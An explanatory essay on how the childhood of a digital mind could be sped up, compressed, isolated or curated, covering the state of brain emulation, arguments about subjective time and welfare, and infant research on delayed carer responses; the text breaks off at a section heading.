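# Fast and designed childhoods for digital minds

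## What a digital mind's childhood would be

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether someone copied it from a brain or built it another way. A digital child is a digital mind that still has to develop the abilities, attachments and values of an adult. No digital child exists, but its childhood could differ greatly from a human one because other people could set how fast the child's mind runs and build the world it grows up in.

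Suppose that engineers reproduce an infant's brain in software, in enough detail for it to behave as the original would, and give it a simulated body, house and companions. Subjective time is time as measured by the mind's own processes, and calendar time is time in the physical world outside the computer. The speed-up factor, *s*, is subjective time divided by calendar time. Eighteen years is about 6,575 days, so at *s* = 200 the infant would turn eighteen after 6,575 / 200 ≈ 33 calendar days. The engineers could also choose every book in the simulated house.

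Peter McCluskey gave an economic reason for wanting such children in *Childhood's Em*, a 2016 essay on his blog Bayesian Investor. He was replying to *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a society made up mostly of emulated people ("ems") but says little about their children. McCluskey expects minds that grow up in such a society to suit it better than people who joined it as adults, and so to be more productive. He also expects ems to keep some of the human wish for children. He thinks the long wait before a child can earn anything would put investors off, but a 33-day childhood removes most of that wait.

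The same features are also worrying, because carers who live at ordinary speed cannot keep up with such a child. Whoever builds its world controls everything it can learn there, and outsiders have about a month to notice that something is going wrong. McCluskey himself thought that growing new minds from emulated embryos would allow more experiments, and a wider range of "tweaks to human minds", than any other route he considered.

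### Three kinds of digital child

The infant in that example is an emulation, a digital mind made by simulating a particular brain, or a growing brain, in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. If it starts as an embryo or a newborn, it grows up through simulated biology. Cells divide and migrate, connections form and then thin out, hormones bring on puberty, and experience shapes the wiring as it does in a human child. McCluskey thought this route would meet the fewest legal obstacles. He also noted that researchers could create emulated embryos in large numbers and keep testing until some model worked, which would be convenient for the researchers but could harm the embryos.

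An uploaded child begins as a human child, or a late fetus, whose brain someone scans. It keeps what it has learned and the people it knows, and the software has to continue the development that biology began. Six of McCluskey's seven scenarios involve uploaded children. He assumes that scanning destroys the brain, so he expects nearly every country to treat uploading a healthy person as murder, and most of his scenarios are ways to avoid that obstacle. Researchers might use aborted fetuses, or children whom a cryonics organisation froze after legal death (one such organisation, Alcor, seemed to have preserved only one person under 21). Wealthy parents might upload and bring their children along. Companies might pay a small country to permit uploading, though he doubted that it would at first set the minimum age much below 16. People might travel to an emulation city's territory to upload,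 and companies might upload children as slaves in places without working law. He gave most of the seven a chance of roughly 50 percent and the last one less. These are one blogger's guesses, and he said he had probably overlooked important issues.

McCluskey has no scenario for the third kind, an artificial learner that starts nearly blank. Instead of copying a brain or an embryo, designers supply an architecture, a learning rule and a stream of experience, and the learner grows up as that experience changes it. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* imagines learners of roughly this sort. Such a learner has no puberty unless someone designs one, and no natural age at which childhood ends, so the designers also decide what counts as an adult. It is doubtful whether today's machine-learning systems have anything like a childhood. A language model acquires abilities, and perhaps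 something like values, during training, but mostly from text that adults wrote rather than from years with a caregiver.

### Why growing a brain is harder than copying one

To emulate an adult brain, researchers need its structure at one moment and the rules by which it works. To emulate development, they also need the rules by which a brain builds itself. McCluskey listed three extra difficulties. First, a growing embryo contains a wider variety of cell types than an adult brain, and he guessed that modelling them would make the job 2 to 5 times harder. Second, researchers would have to observe fetal development in finer detail than single cells, either inside wombs or in fetuses grown outside them, although he thought chimpanzee embryos could supply much of the data. Third, small errors in modelling cell division could build up into large ones over many divisions.

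A rough calculation illustrates the last problem. One cell must double about 36 times to reach the 86 billion neurons of a human brain. If a model overshoots the number of new cells by 1 percent in every round, the final count is 1.01³⁶ ≈ 1.43 times too high. At 5 percent per round, it is 5.8 times too high. Real embryos correct many such errors through signals between cells, but an emulation would do so only if its makers had modelled those signals too. McCluskey was unsure how serious the problem would be, and this calculation does not settle the question.

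His list has neither hormones nor a body in it, and both look unavoidable. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, set out what a model needs before it counts as even a minimal emulation. Their conditions include:

- a complete and verified wiring diagram
- roughly the whole body
- diverse cell types, possibly beyond neurons
- interacting systems of neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits respond
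- the growth and pruning of connections

The last of these is most of what has to happen for a child, though a modeller who wants only ten minutes of adult behaviour might be able to omit it.

The data problem is worse for changes over time. Mapping a brain's wiring means slicing up dead tissue, so nobody can map the same brain at two ages. Researchers have to piece development together from different individuals. The nearest they have to a full series is a set of wiring diagrams for five developmental stages of the worm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons. Recordings of living brains last minutes or hours. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, they are at least a hundred to a thousand times shorter than the animal's life in every species.

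McCluskey still concluded that emulating an embryo "isn't obviously much harder" than emulating a brain. He was thinking of what a society of emulations could manage, and an extra million years of their labour would only slow such a society down a bit. His view has some merit, since the makers of a brain that grows its own wiring don't have to map anyone's. But the factor of 2 to 5 covers only cell types, has no calculation behind it, and is probably too low for present-day laboratories.

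### Where brain emulation stands

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, which only has to match outputs. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. By this standard, nobody has emulated any animal. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm. Complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals such as the worm and the fruit fly. In mice and humans, the largest densely mapped pieces of brain are about a cubic millimetre each.

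Crude human-scale brain simulations do exist. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons describes how researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simulated neurons on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. They extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections. The model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, which took about ten hours. At that rate, simulating eighteen years would take 2,160 years. Completing that childhood in 33 days would require a machine 24,000 times faster, and the simulated brain would still be cruder than a real one and would not grow.

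Most of the recent excitement has been about the fruit fly. In March 2026, a demonstration by the company Eon Systems spread widely as the first "upload" of a fly. It showed a model of about 140,000 neurons steering a simulated body towards food. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest and concedes that learning, plasticity and hormonal changes are largely missing. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, goes further in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It objects that the simulated body already contained routines for walking and grooming, so even random signals could have produced something that looked like a fly.

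*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) partly answers that objection. The researchers built a network of 172,433 neurons from the wiring of one adult female fly and put it, untrained, in a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources spread over nine arenas. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number and type of connections, the same body under the same rules reached 18 percent, so the body alone does not explain the result. The simulated fly could also learn to avoid an odour after the researchers reduced one class of connection to 0.15 of its measured strength.

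That is a real advance, but we can learn little about childhood from it, because the wiring came from an adult and the learning adjusted the strength of existing connections without growing new ones. Flies are also an easy case. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that fly brains are highly stereotyped and that their wiring drives what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning. Human infants are among the animals that depend on learning most.

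Schons, who led the 2025 report project, expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. His optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that AI will shorten this as much as some readers expect, because so many steps involve physical work on tissue. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, also estimates a few decades, but this is hardly an independent check, since one of the institute's researchers co-wrote the 2025 report. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, assembled from many individuals' data. If so, an emulated infant who is not a copy of any one person may be possible before anyone can upload a particular child.

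Artificial learners may come sooner than either. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, which is narrower than this report's usual definition, and asked only about systems with at least roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. The median estimate was a 20 percent chance that such a system would exist by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Respondents gave a median of 50 percent to the first digital mind being a machine-learning system, 15 percent to its being a brain simulation, and 20 percent to no digital mind ever existing. Yet they thought brain simulations were more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of experience in principle, at 88 percent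 against 70.

These numbers call for caution because, as Caviola and Saad say, their sample probably has too many people who take digital minds seriously. The difference between groups supports this concern. For 2040, the median was about 50 percent among digital-minds researchers and 15 percent among the seven professional forecasters. The written answers list "digital mind children" among the reasons people might want digital minds. Another comment, directly relevant to upbringing, is that artificial systems acquire their abilities in a different order from animals and may therefore lack structures that consciousness needs.

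### Four things done to a childhood

The 33-day childhood bundles together several changes, each of which could happen without the others.

- Acceleration means running the same development, with the same experiences, at a higher speed-up factor: a child lives eighteen full years among companions who run as fast as it does, and is done in 33 days.
- Compression means reaching adulthood with fewer subjective years of experience: the designers cut the idle and repetitive stretches, and the child is an adult after six years.
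- Isolation means growing up without company that responds: an infant runs at ordinary speed in a well-furnished house where nobody ever answers its cries.
- Curation means that others deliberately choose what a developing mind meets and what they keep from it: a child has loving company and all its eighteen years, and a library from which someone has removed every mention of war.

From outside, acceleration and compression can look identical. The calendar length of a childhood is its subjective length divided by the running speed *s*, so eighteen years at *s* = 200 and six years at *s* = 67 both end after about 33 days. Only the second child has missed anything, and by one argument the first could not tell that it was running fast. Acceleration shortens the wait, but the computer still has to run all eighteen years. Compression also cuts the computing bill, so an owner who pays for computing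 has a reason to prefer it.

The changes can also cause one another. Acceleration produces isolation if the carers stay at ordinary speed, and curation can turn into compression if it removes enough. Curation is a matter of degree, since every human parent does some of it, but a digital childhood could be curated more completely than a human one. A human parent can choose a school but not the weather, the neighbours or the laws of physics.

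Software adds another means of control because a digital mind's state can be saved and restored. That state is a set of stored values at a given instant, and a copy of them is called a checkpoint. A useful checkpoint includes the simulated body and surroundings as well as the brain. Restoring it, called a rollback, returns the mind to the saved moment, and the mind loses everything it has lived through since. If the program is deterministic and the inputs are the same, the child will live the same afternoon again. If an input changes, the two afternoons will diverge, so one saved infant could have many childhoods. Minnick and colleagues already do something similar with their fly. They ran its single wiring diagram as twenty "flies" with different inputs and starting conditions, and then again with part of the brain disabled.

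Storage would not be much of an obstacle. Schons puts the working memory of a simple human-scale model at 1 to 3 petabytes, so monthly checkpoints over an eighteen-year childhood would take up roughly 200 to 650 petabytes. That is comparable to an estimate he cites of about 500 petabytes for the images needed to map a single mouse brain.

The evidence on how any of this would affect a child is all indirect. For isolation, it comes from children who grew up in orphanages with little responsive care, and from animals that experimenters deprived of company or sight. Compression and curation have looser parallels in human upbringing and a few in artificial neural networks. These findings apply most readily to an emulated human brain, which would share the machinery that deprivation damages. They apply least readily to an artificial learner, the kind of digital mind that Caviola and Saad's respondents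 expect first. Nobody has ever run a human brain at a different speed, so claims about acceleration have to rest on argument.

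## What speeding up a mind changes and what it leaves the same

A digital child who lived through the same childhood a hundred times faster would grow into the same adult, as long as everything around it ran a hundred times faster too. The argument for this depends only on how a simulation works, not on any theory of child development.

### The invariance argument

A simulation advances in steps. At each step, the computer applies a fixed rule F to xₙ, a complete description of the child and its surroundings, to work out the next description, xₙ₊₁ = F(xₙ). If each step stands for a tenth of a millisecond of the child's life, a computer that takes a tenth of a millisecond per step runs the child at *s* = 1, and one that takes a microsecond runs it at *s* = 100. Both computers start from the same x₀ and apply the same F, so they produce the same state at every one of the 5.7 trillion steps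 in an eighteen-year childhood.

The argument has four premises:

1. Everything that affects the child, including its body, its house and everyone it meets, is part of the simulated state.
2. The rule is deterministic, so a given state always leads to the same next state.
3. Nothing in the rule depends on how long the computer spends on a step.
4. The child's development, behaviour and beliefs depend only on the sequence of states.

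If all four hold, changing the speed does not change the child's development. The child cannot notice the change, because noticing would make its sequence of states differ between the two speeds, and the sequences are the same. Its clocks, its heartbeat and its parents' voices all speed up together. Someone could tell the child how fast it runs, but it could not find out by looking. The speed can also vary. If the operators halt the computer overnight between two steps, the child's afternoon continues without a gap.

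A program that uses true randomness will produce a different childhood on every run, at any speed, and running it faster doesn't make any particular kind of childhood more likely. Engineers can also gain speed by taking longer steps or leaving out connections. These shortcuts are a bigger worry than randomness because they change the rule F, so the argument no longer covers the child who results.

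Machine-learning researchers also rely on speed making no difference when they train a program in a game that pauses while the program chooses its move. The program learns the same things however fast the computer runs. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) calls this setup turn-based interaction.

### A childhood in days or minutes

The 33-day childhood assumed *s* = 200. Other speeds give very different lengths.

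| Speed-up factor *s* | Calendar time for 18 subjective years | Subjective time in one calendar minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 years | 1 minute |
| 10 | 1.8 years | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 66 days | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 6.6 days | 17 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5 minutes | 1.9 years |

The last row has some basis in physics. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, think it should be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one, because the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about half a millionth of the speed of light. Simulations of small pieces of brain already run faster than real time. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, ran a full-scale model of a small patch of cortex at such a speed on a single conventional computing node. They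 wanted the speed partly to study learning and development, which take hours and days.

### Whatever stays slow

The easiest premise to break is that everything affecting the child is inside the simulation. In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024), researchers ran a model of an insect's brain at 1,000 times biological speed on a chip with brain-like circuits. They had to speed up the simulated body and surroundings by the same factor to keep them on the same time scale as the brain.

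Nobody can speed up the physical world to match a faster mind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an emulated person who runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain and watches the world through a video camera. One second in the outside world feels to them like about 17 minutes. When someone drops a coffee mug, the emulated person finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while the mug falls.

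For a child, this would affect learning as well as how the world looks. A robot body that trips takes about half a second to hit the ground, which is 50 subjective seconds at *s* = 100, so learning to balance would be nothing like it is for a human toddler. A daily newspaper would arrive every 100 subjective days, with only 66 issues in the child's whole childhood. At *s* = 1,000, a network request that takes a tenth of a second would last 100 subjective seconds. Human carers would seem slow to the child in the same way.

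A simulation can avoid the mismatch by pausing until the outside reply arrives. The child doesn't notice the pause, but the average speed drops quickly. If a child at *s* = 1,000 needs one reply per subjective minute, and each reply takes one calendar second, then each subjective minute takes 1.06 calendar seconds and the average speed-up is only 57.

Part of the mind itself could also stay slow. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) describes a system whose analog neurons run 10,000 times faster than biological ones because of the properties of its transistors and capacitors. *The importance of space and time in neuromorphic cognitive agents* (Indiveri and Sandamirskaya, 2019) describes circuits designed to run in real time. An engineer who put a child's memory on real-time circuits and the rest of its mind on a computer at *s* = 100 would make a different mind, because its memory would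 run a hundred times slower than the rest. The mind would also be different if whatever sets the timing of a developmental window stayed slow.

Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*, argue that for many computers, timing is part of the task itself. In the Atari 2600 version of *Pac-Man*, for example, the television drew a line every 63.6 microseconds and the program had to change the picture partway through a line, so the program could run too fast as well as too slow. They suggest that the brain also has to meet deadlines, set by its body and surroundings. If so, speeding up a brain without speeding up its body would affect how well it works. This is consistent with the invariance argument, since an Atari and a television sped up by the same factor would still play the game.

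There is some experimental evidence on how a mismatch in speed affects what is worth learning. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studied game-playing programs in worlds that kept moving while the programs planned. In its version of *Pac-Man*, the program could plan for one to four frames, simulating 32 continuations of the game per frame, while it steered by reflex. Across five games, programs that used a small trained network to choose how long to plan did better than programs that always planned for the same length of time, because some situations reward careful planning and others demand an immediate reaction. If the planner ran four times faster and the ghosts did not, it could finish its longest plan within a single frame and would have much less need to learn when to hurry. A child who grew up at *s* = 100 among physical objects would presumably miss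 that lesson too, and would be poorly prepared for a world that moved as fast as the child did.

### Whether experience keeps pace

The four premises concern development, behaviour and belief, so they don't establish that the fast child feels what the slow child feels. That conclusion requires a further premise, that experience also depends only on the sequence of states.

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, include physical time among fourteen challenges to digital consciousness or to computational accounts of it. Computation is usually defined by its steps, regardless of how long they take. If someone pauses a simulated mind halfway through an experience and restarts it 1,000 years later, it is unclear whether the experience stretches over the interval or there is nothing in between. They conclude that such cases may call for a definition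 of computation that includes timing, but they don't rule out a conscious computer.

*Timeless flow of consciousness* (Pruss, 2020) describes a computer made of perfectly rigid, perfectly meshing gears. It would compute instantly, so a single turn of a crank could carry out all the computation of a life. Pruss concludes that either computational theories of mind are false or the flow of consciousness needs no real time. Such gears cannot exist, so no childhood will run at infinite speed. But anyone who finds a timeless lifetime absurd has a reason to doubt that only the sequence of states matters.

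The best argument on the other side is in Kalish (2024), *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. If every process in a person's mind slowed down while experience carried on at its old rate, the person would experience talking to you before the conversation took place. If the processes sped up and experience did not, the person would answer you before experiencing your question. Kalish finds both outcomes absurd, which seems right for any mind whose experience is connected to its behaviour. Kalish admits that the argument assumes the simulation is conscious and that no crucial process is limited to one speed.

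### How much good and harm a fast childhood holds

Even if the fast child feels everything the slow child feels, it is disputed whether 66 calendar days of childhood contain as much happiness or misery as the slow child's eighteen years.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, under which, where the duration of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts." They don't argue for the principle, but illustrate it with a four-year prison sentence for an emulated person. At *s* = 1,000, four calendar years would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would last a day and a half. They distinguish subjective duration from a mistake about time, such as thinking it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two. On their principle, a childhood contains the same amount of good and harm at every speed.

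The philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes this in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), arguing that nobody has explained felt duration in a way that makes it matter in itself. On one account he considers, time feels slow when our thoughts run fast relative to the events we perceive, as for the driver in a car accident who reported that a few seconds seemed like five minutes. Mogensen replies that a pain is no worse merely because our thoughts move faster while we have it. On the other account, experience comes in discrete frames, like a film, and time feels longer when there are more of them, but dividing the same pain into more frames does not obviously add any pain.

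More frames could matter if there were unconscious gaps between them, because extra frames might fill the gaps. If a frame lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap lasts *y*, filling every gap would multiply the pain by at most 1 + *y*/*x*, or two when frames and gaps are equally long. The increase would come from spending more clock time in pain, so it doesn't support measuring pain by subjective time.

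The obvious objection to Mogensen, which is close to the invariance argument, is that a life is equally good at any speed if the person living it can't tell the difference. He imagines that engineers record every neural event in the life of a woman called Simone and replay it in simulation, once in under an hour and once over decades. Neither copy can tell how fast it is running, so many people conclude that the two lives are equally good. Mogensen answers by imagining a mind that has almost no memory and feels one unchanging pain, for either one second or two. We can pair each moment *t* of the short pain with the moment 2*t* of the long one, and the two moments in each pair will feel the same. Yet the longer pain is surely worse, so two experiences can match moment for moment without being equally bad. Another objection is that both simulations carry out the same computation. Mogensen replies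 that a model of computation that leaves out time is an incomplete model of experience, because experience unfolds in time.

Mogensen's counterexample is weaker against digital minds than it looks. The computing steps of Simone's fast and slow lives can be matched one to one, but those of a one-second and a two-second pain can't, because at a given speed the longer pain takes twice as many steps. The counterexample works only if experience fills the clock time continuously, which is close to what is in dispute. A commenter on Mogensen's summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, raised another difficulty. A higher clock speed shortens the idle delay between a processor's steps but doesn't make signals cross the chip faster. If the delays are like unconsciousness, the fast and slow lives contain equal amounts of conscious clock time. This argument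 would not apply to a speed-up that comes from faster circuits.

Kalish, replying to a 2023 preprint of Mogensen's paper, defends the idea that subjective time is the speed of thought. Suppose you woke up in an arcade and learned that your whole life had been a game lasting a few minutes. It would be hard to accept that your life had counted for only a few minutes. Kalish then considers two ways to add up welfare. Let E(*t*) be how well things are going for the child at clock time *t*, and T(*t*) the subjective time it has lived through by then. If welfare is a quantity that exists in the universe, the total is ∫E(*t*)d*t*. If what matters is how much happens to a subject, the total is ∫E(*t*)T′(*t*)d*t*, where T′(*t*) is *s*. When E is constant, a childhood of eighteen subjective years at *s* = 100 comes to 0.18E on the first formula and 18E on the second.

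Kalish compares this with measuring a hormone. A slower brain takes longer to process the same amount of hormone, but it doesn't process more of it. This is a good reason to doubt that clock time is the natural measure. The weak point is the assumption that a faster stream of thought means more of the subject. Mogensen objected that we might just as well identify with our feelings as with our thoughts. Kalish can "almost believe" the theory but doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

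The choice between subjective and clock time makes a large practical difference. Take a child who grows up at *s* = 100 and then lives for 60 years at ordinary speed. By subjective time, childhood is 18 years out of 78, or 23 percent of the life. By clock time, it is 0.3 percent, and an owner could excuse a miserable childhood for the sake of a slightly better adulthood. The owner could not excuse lasting damage this way, because it would go on hurting the adult for 60 calendar years. Using clock time also implies that carers could benefit a child by running its illnesses fast and its happy times slowly, though the child would never notice the difference.

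Mogensen is far from certain. In his summary he puts a 10 to 30 percent chance on morally relevant differences in the rate of experience between animal species, and says that people should give significantly less weight to fast digital minds. But even with a 20 percent chance that subjective time is the right measure, the expected weight of the 66-day childhood is 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 0.18 ≈ 3.7 years, so carers who took the doubt seriously would still have to treat those 66 days as years of somebody's life.

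### Harms of speed and harms of mismatch

Speed by itself could therefore do harm in two ways. If welfare should be measured in clock time, a fast childhood reduces a happy child's total happiness, though also an unhappy child's total misery. And if experience depends on physical timing, speed might distort or remove it. No psychological test could detect either harm, because neither would show in the child's behaviour or in the adult it became.

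The more familiar harms arise only when something is slower than the child: comfort comes too late, waits are long and empty, or the child's reflexes suit the wrong pace. But a child whose equally fast carers neglect it will develop just as badly at *s* = 100 as at *s* = 1, and outsiders will have fewer days to find out.

A mismatch can also appear after a childhood that had none. Suppose a child grows up at *s* = 100 in a closed world where everyone keeps pace with it, and on its eighteenth birthday the operators slow it to *s* = 1 so that it can meet its relatives outside. Nothing in its mind changes, but only 66 days have passed outside, and a cousin born on the same day is only two months old.

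## Raising a child who runs faster than its carers

Human carers who look after a fast child from outside its simulation would reply too late and provide too little care in each of the child's days. More staff can make up for the shortage of care but cannot shorten the delay.

### Late replies and too little care

If a baby at *s* = 100 makes a sound and its carer starts to answer after 0.7 seconds, the baby has already waited 70 subjective seconds. The full wait is longer, because a one-second cry lasts a hundredth of a second in calendar time and software has to stretch it before a person can hear it. The carer listens for one second, reacts after 0.7 seconds and says something soothing for three. The baby could not hear that voice live, because a pitch of 200 hertz would reach it as 2 hertz, far below the range of human hearing. The software therefore has to wait for the carer to finish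 and then play the recording at the baby's speed. This takes 4.7 calendar seconds in total, so the baby hears the reply almost eight subjective minutes after it starts to cry.

At *s* = 100, a subjective day lasts 14.4 calendar minutes, so carers who take turns round the clock can provide at most 14.4 minutes of care per subjective day. That adds up to about 1,580 hours over the whole childhood. A parent who spends four hours a day with an ordinary child reaches the same total in thirteen months.

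| Speed-up factor *s* | Subjective wait for a reply after 0.7 seconds | Most care one carer at a time can give per subjective day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 seconds | 12 hours |
| 10 | 7 seconds | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 100 | 70 seconds | 14.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 11 minutes 40 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 8 days | less than a tenth of a second |

An owner with enough money could fill the child's day anyway. If 34 carers at a time record songs, stories and games, software can play the recordings one after another at the child's speed and cover eight hours of every subjective day. Three shifts would take about 100 people. But a recording can't react to what the child has just done, so the child would get no contingent responses, meaning reactions that promptly follow its own actions and depend on them.

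Delay is most serious for babies, who can't communicate in writing, and matters less as a child gets older. A twelve-year-old at *s* = 100 who writes to a human tutor and gets an answer ten calendar minutes later has waited about 17 subjective hours, which is tolerable for a question about algebra.

### What infants do when nobody answers properly

Psychologists who study conversation-like exchanges between mothers and babies set a time limit for what counts as a prompt reply. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* (Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe, 2022) reviews studies that set the limit at one second and another that set it at two. By those standards, a carer who answers after 0.7 seconds is prompt only up to a speed of *s* = 1.4 or *s* = 2.9. The limits are conventions for scoring videos, not measures of the longest delay a baby can bear, but they suggest that trouble could begin at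 speeds far below 100.

A fast baby could do little to make up for a slow carer. *Early development of turn-taking in vocal interaction between mothers and infants* notes that researchers still disagree about how much young infants contribute to turn-taking and how much adults fit their talk around the infant. Terrace and colleagues report that four-month-olds and their mothers adjust to each other, but the mothers adjust more.

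The best-known experiment on missing replies is the still-face procedure, which Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced in 1978. A mother plays with her baby as usual. She then looks towards the baby with a blank expression for a minute or more, without speaking, touching or reacting, before playing again. Babies typically look away, smile less and become upset. Their distress often continues after the mother resumes play, according to *Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face*.

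To a child at *s* = 100, even the most affectionate carer would look frozen on live video. A two-second smile would last more than three subjective minutes. A one-minute still face would take 0.6 calendar seconds, so every ordinary pause would be long enough for one.

The child might not be permanently distressed, because the still-face procedure works by breaking an expectation, and a baby who has only ever seen frozen faces may not expect anything else. Vreden, Ndyareeba and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Variation in Emotional Reactivity and Regulation in Infants*, tested 138 ten-month-olds in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and the UK. In all three places, the babies smiled less and looked at their mothers less during the still face. Distress rose in the two urban groups but not in rural Uganda, where mothers often carry babies on their backs and play face to face less. Vreden and colleagues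 suggest that these babies may be less surprised when the play stops.

Other results fit this explanation less well. In *Universality without uniformity*, three-month-olds in rural Ecuador looked away from an unresponsive experimenter more sharply than German babies did. Babies in the same place also differ. In *The association of maternal-infant interactive behavior, dyadic frontal alpha asymmetry*, 68 percent of infants showed the expected fall in positive emotion, but only 53 percent showed the expected rise in negative emotion. Because babies' reactions vary this much, calm is poor evidence that a fast child is getting what it needs.

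A still face removes the mother's smiles as well as their timing. In 1985, Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen changed only the timing, using a method that *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the “Uncanny Valley”* calls the double-video paradigm. Mother and baby first see each other over live video, and then the baby watches a recording of the mother from that session, in which the same smiles come at the wrong moments. Murray and Trevarthen found that babies of two to three months became puzzled or upset, but they tested only a handful. Philippe Rochat, Ulric Neisser and Viorica Marian could not reproduce the effect in 1998. Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues reproduced it in two-month-olds a year later, after removing the break between the live picture and the recording. Terrace and colleagues conclude that by four months, and earlier in some studies, babies react to the replay much as they do to a still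 face.

These replays all showed behaviour from an earlier stretch of play, so the experiments compare prompt replies with unrelated ones. They didn't test a steady lag of, say, seven or seventy seconds. For a fast baby, a late reply may differ little from an unrelated one. Seventy seconds after a baby has laughed, it may be crying or chewing its foot, and a smile that answers the laugh will look unrelated to anything.

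Bad timing also affects what babies learn. Terrace and colleagues describe an experiment in which mothers answered nine-month-olds' babbling with particular kinds of sound. Babies whose mothers' answers followed their babbling took up the patterns of their mothers' speech, but babies who heard recorded answers out of step with their babbling did not. In another experiment, nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes spent twelve sessions with Mandarin speakers and kept the ability to tell Mandarin sounds apart. Babies who got the same speakers on video or audio lost it, as did babies who heard no Mandarin. These results suggest that the 34 carers' recordings may not work well. But the experiments measured short-term effects on speech, so we can't infer from them what eighteen years of bad timing would do.

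*Neonatal face-to-face interactions promote later social behaviour in infant rhesus monkeys* also provides experimental evidence that more care helps. Researchers randomly assigned 48 nursery-reared monkeys to standard care, extra handling by people with covered faces, or extra handling with face-to-face contact. The extra care lasted four weeks. At two months, the monkeys given face-to-face contact watched a video of other monkeys for longer than one of a geometric shape. The people giving the extra care could also respond to the infants, so the experiment doesn't show what extra time would do without prompt responses.

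### Carers who keep pace

The most complete remedy is to run the carers at the child's speed, which by the invariance argument removes the mismatch. The carers must then be digital minds too, so somebody must first emulate an adult or build an artificial carer of similar ability. Running two parents as well as the child would triple the number of minds to run. The parents would also spend eighteen years raising the child while only 66 days passed for their friends outside.

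This remedy moves the delay from between child and carers to between the fast community and everyone else, which could make the two cultures drift apart. Groups stay similar when news, slang and criticism pass between them faster than either group changes. If an exchange of messages takes *d* calendar days, the fast group waits *s* × *d* subjective days for it. At *s* = 100, a daily exchange therefore takes 100 subjective days, about as long as mail by sailing ship between Europe and its distant colonies. In ten calendar years, the fast community would live through a thousand subjective years, and a thousand years of change have made Old English unreadable to most English speakers today.

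At *s* = 1,000,000, two fast communities could also drift apart. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so a message between opposite sides of the planet would take at least 18 subjective hours.

A fast community could start with a copy of every book and film in the world, so delay need not leave it ignorant. Recordings might also slow changes in its speech. But during the child's eighteen years, the outside world would produce only 66 days' worth of new books, jokes and arguments, and the community would produce the rest. The child would grow up with the community's habits, even if the outsiders who paid for its childhood had intended something else. That need not harm the child unless it later has to live among those outsiders.

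### Slowing the child down for company

Carers could instead run the child fast when it is alone and at ordinary speed when it needs them. Chiang (2010), in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, imagines a company that does this with "digients", digital animals that can learn to talk, which it breeds and sells as pets. A new digient knows practically nothing and needs a few subjective months to learn to see, move its limbs and deal with solid objects. The company runs that stage in about a week, which is roughly 13 times normal speed if "a few months" means three. It then switches to real time for language and social life.

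A human infant has no such stage to hurry through. A fetus can respond to sounds from about the 26th week, and newborns prefer their own mother's voice, according to Terrace and colleagues. By two months, babies take turns in exchanges of sounds. An emulated infant that spent its first months alone at high speed would miss all of this. The schedule could suit only an artificial learner whose designers had separated learning about objects from learning about people.

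How quickly an emulated child can grow up depends on how much of its day needs human company. If that share is *f* and the child runs at *s* times human speed the rest of the time, its average speed-up is 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*), which stays below 1/*f* however large *s* is. A child that needs six hours of company in every 24 and spends the rest at *s* = 100 averages 3.9 times human speed, just under its limit of 4, and its eighteen years take about 4.6 calendar years.

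These figures assume that a carer is always available. The company in Chiang's novella has trainers in the United States, England and Australia, and it runs the digients' equivalent of sleep at high speed so that training can continue round the clock. Such a child would have a rota of carers, and research on orphanages offers evidence about how frequent changes of carer affect human children. The alternative is to pause the child whenever its one regular carer goes home. If the carer works eight hours a day, the childhood takes nearly fourteen years and most of the advantage is lost.

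### Automated carers

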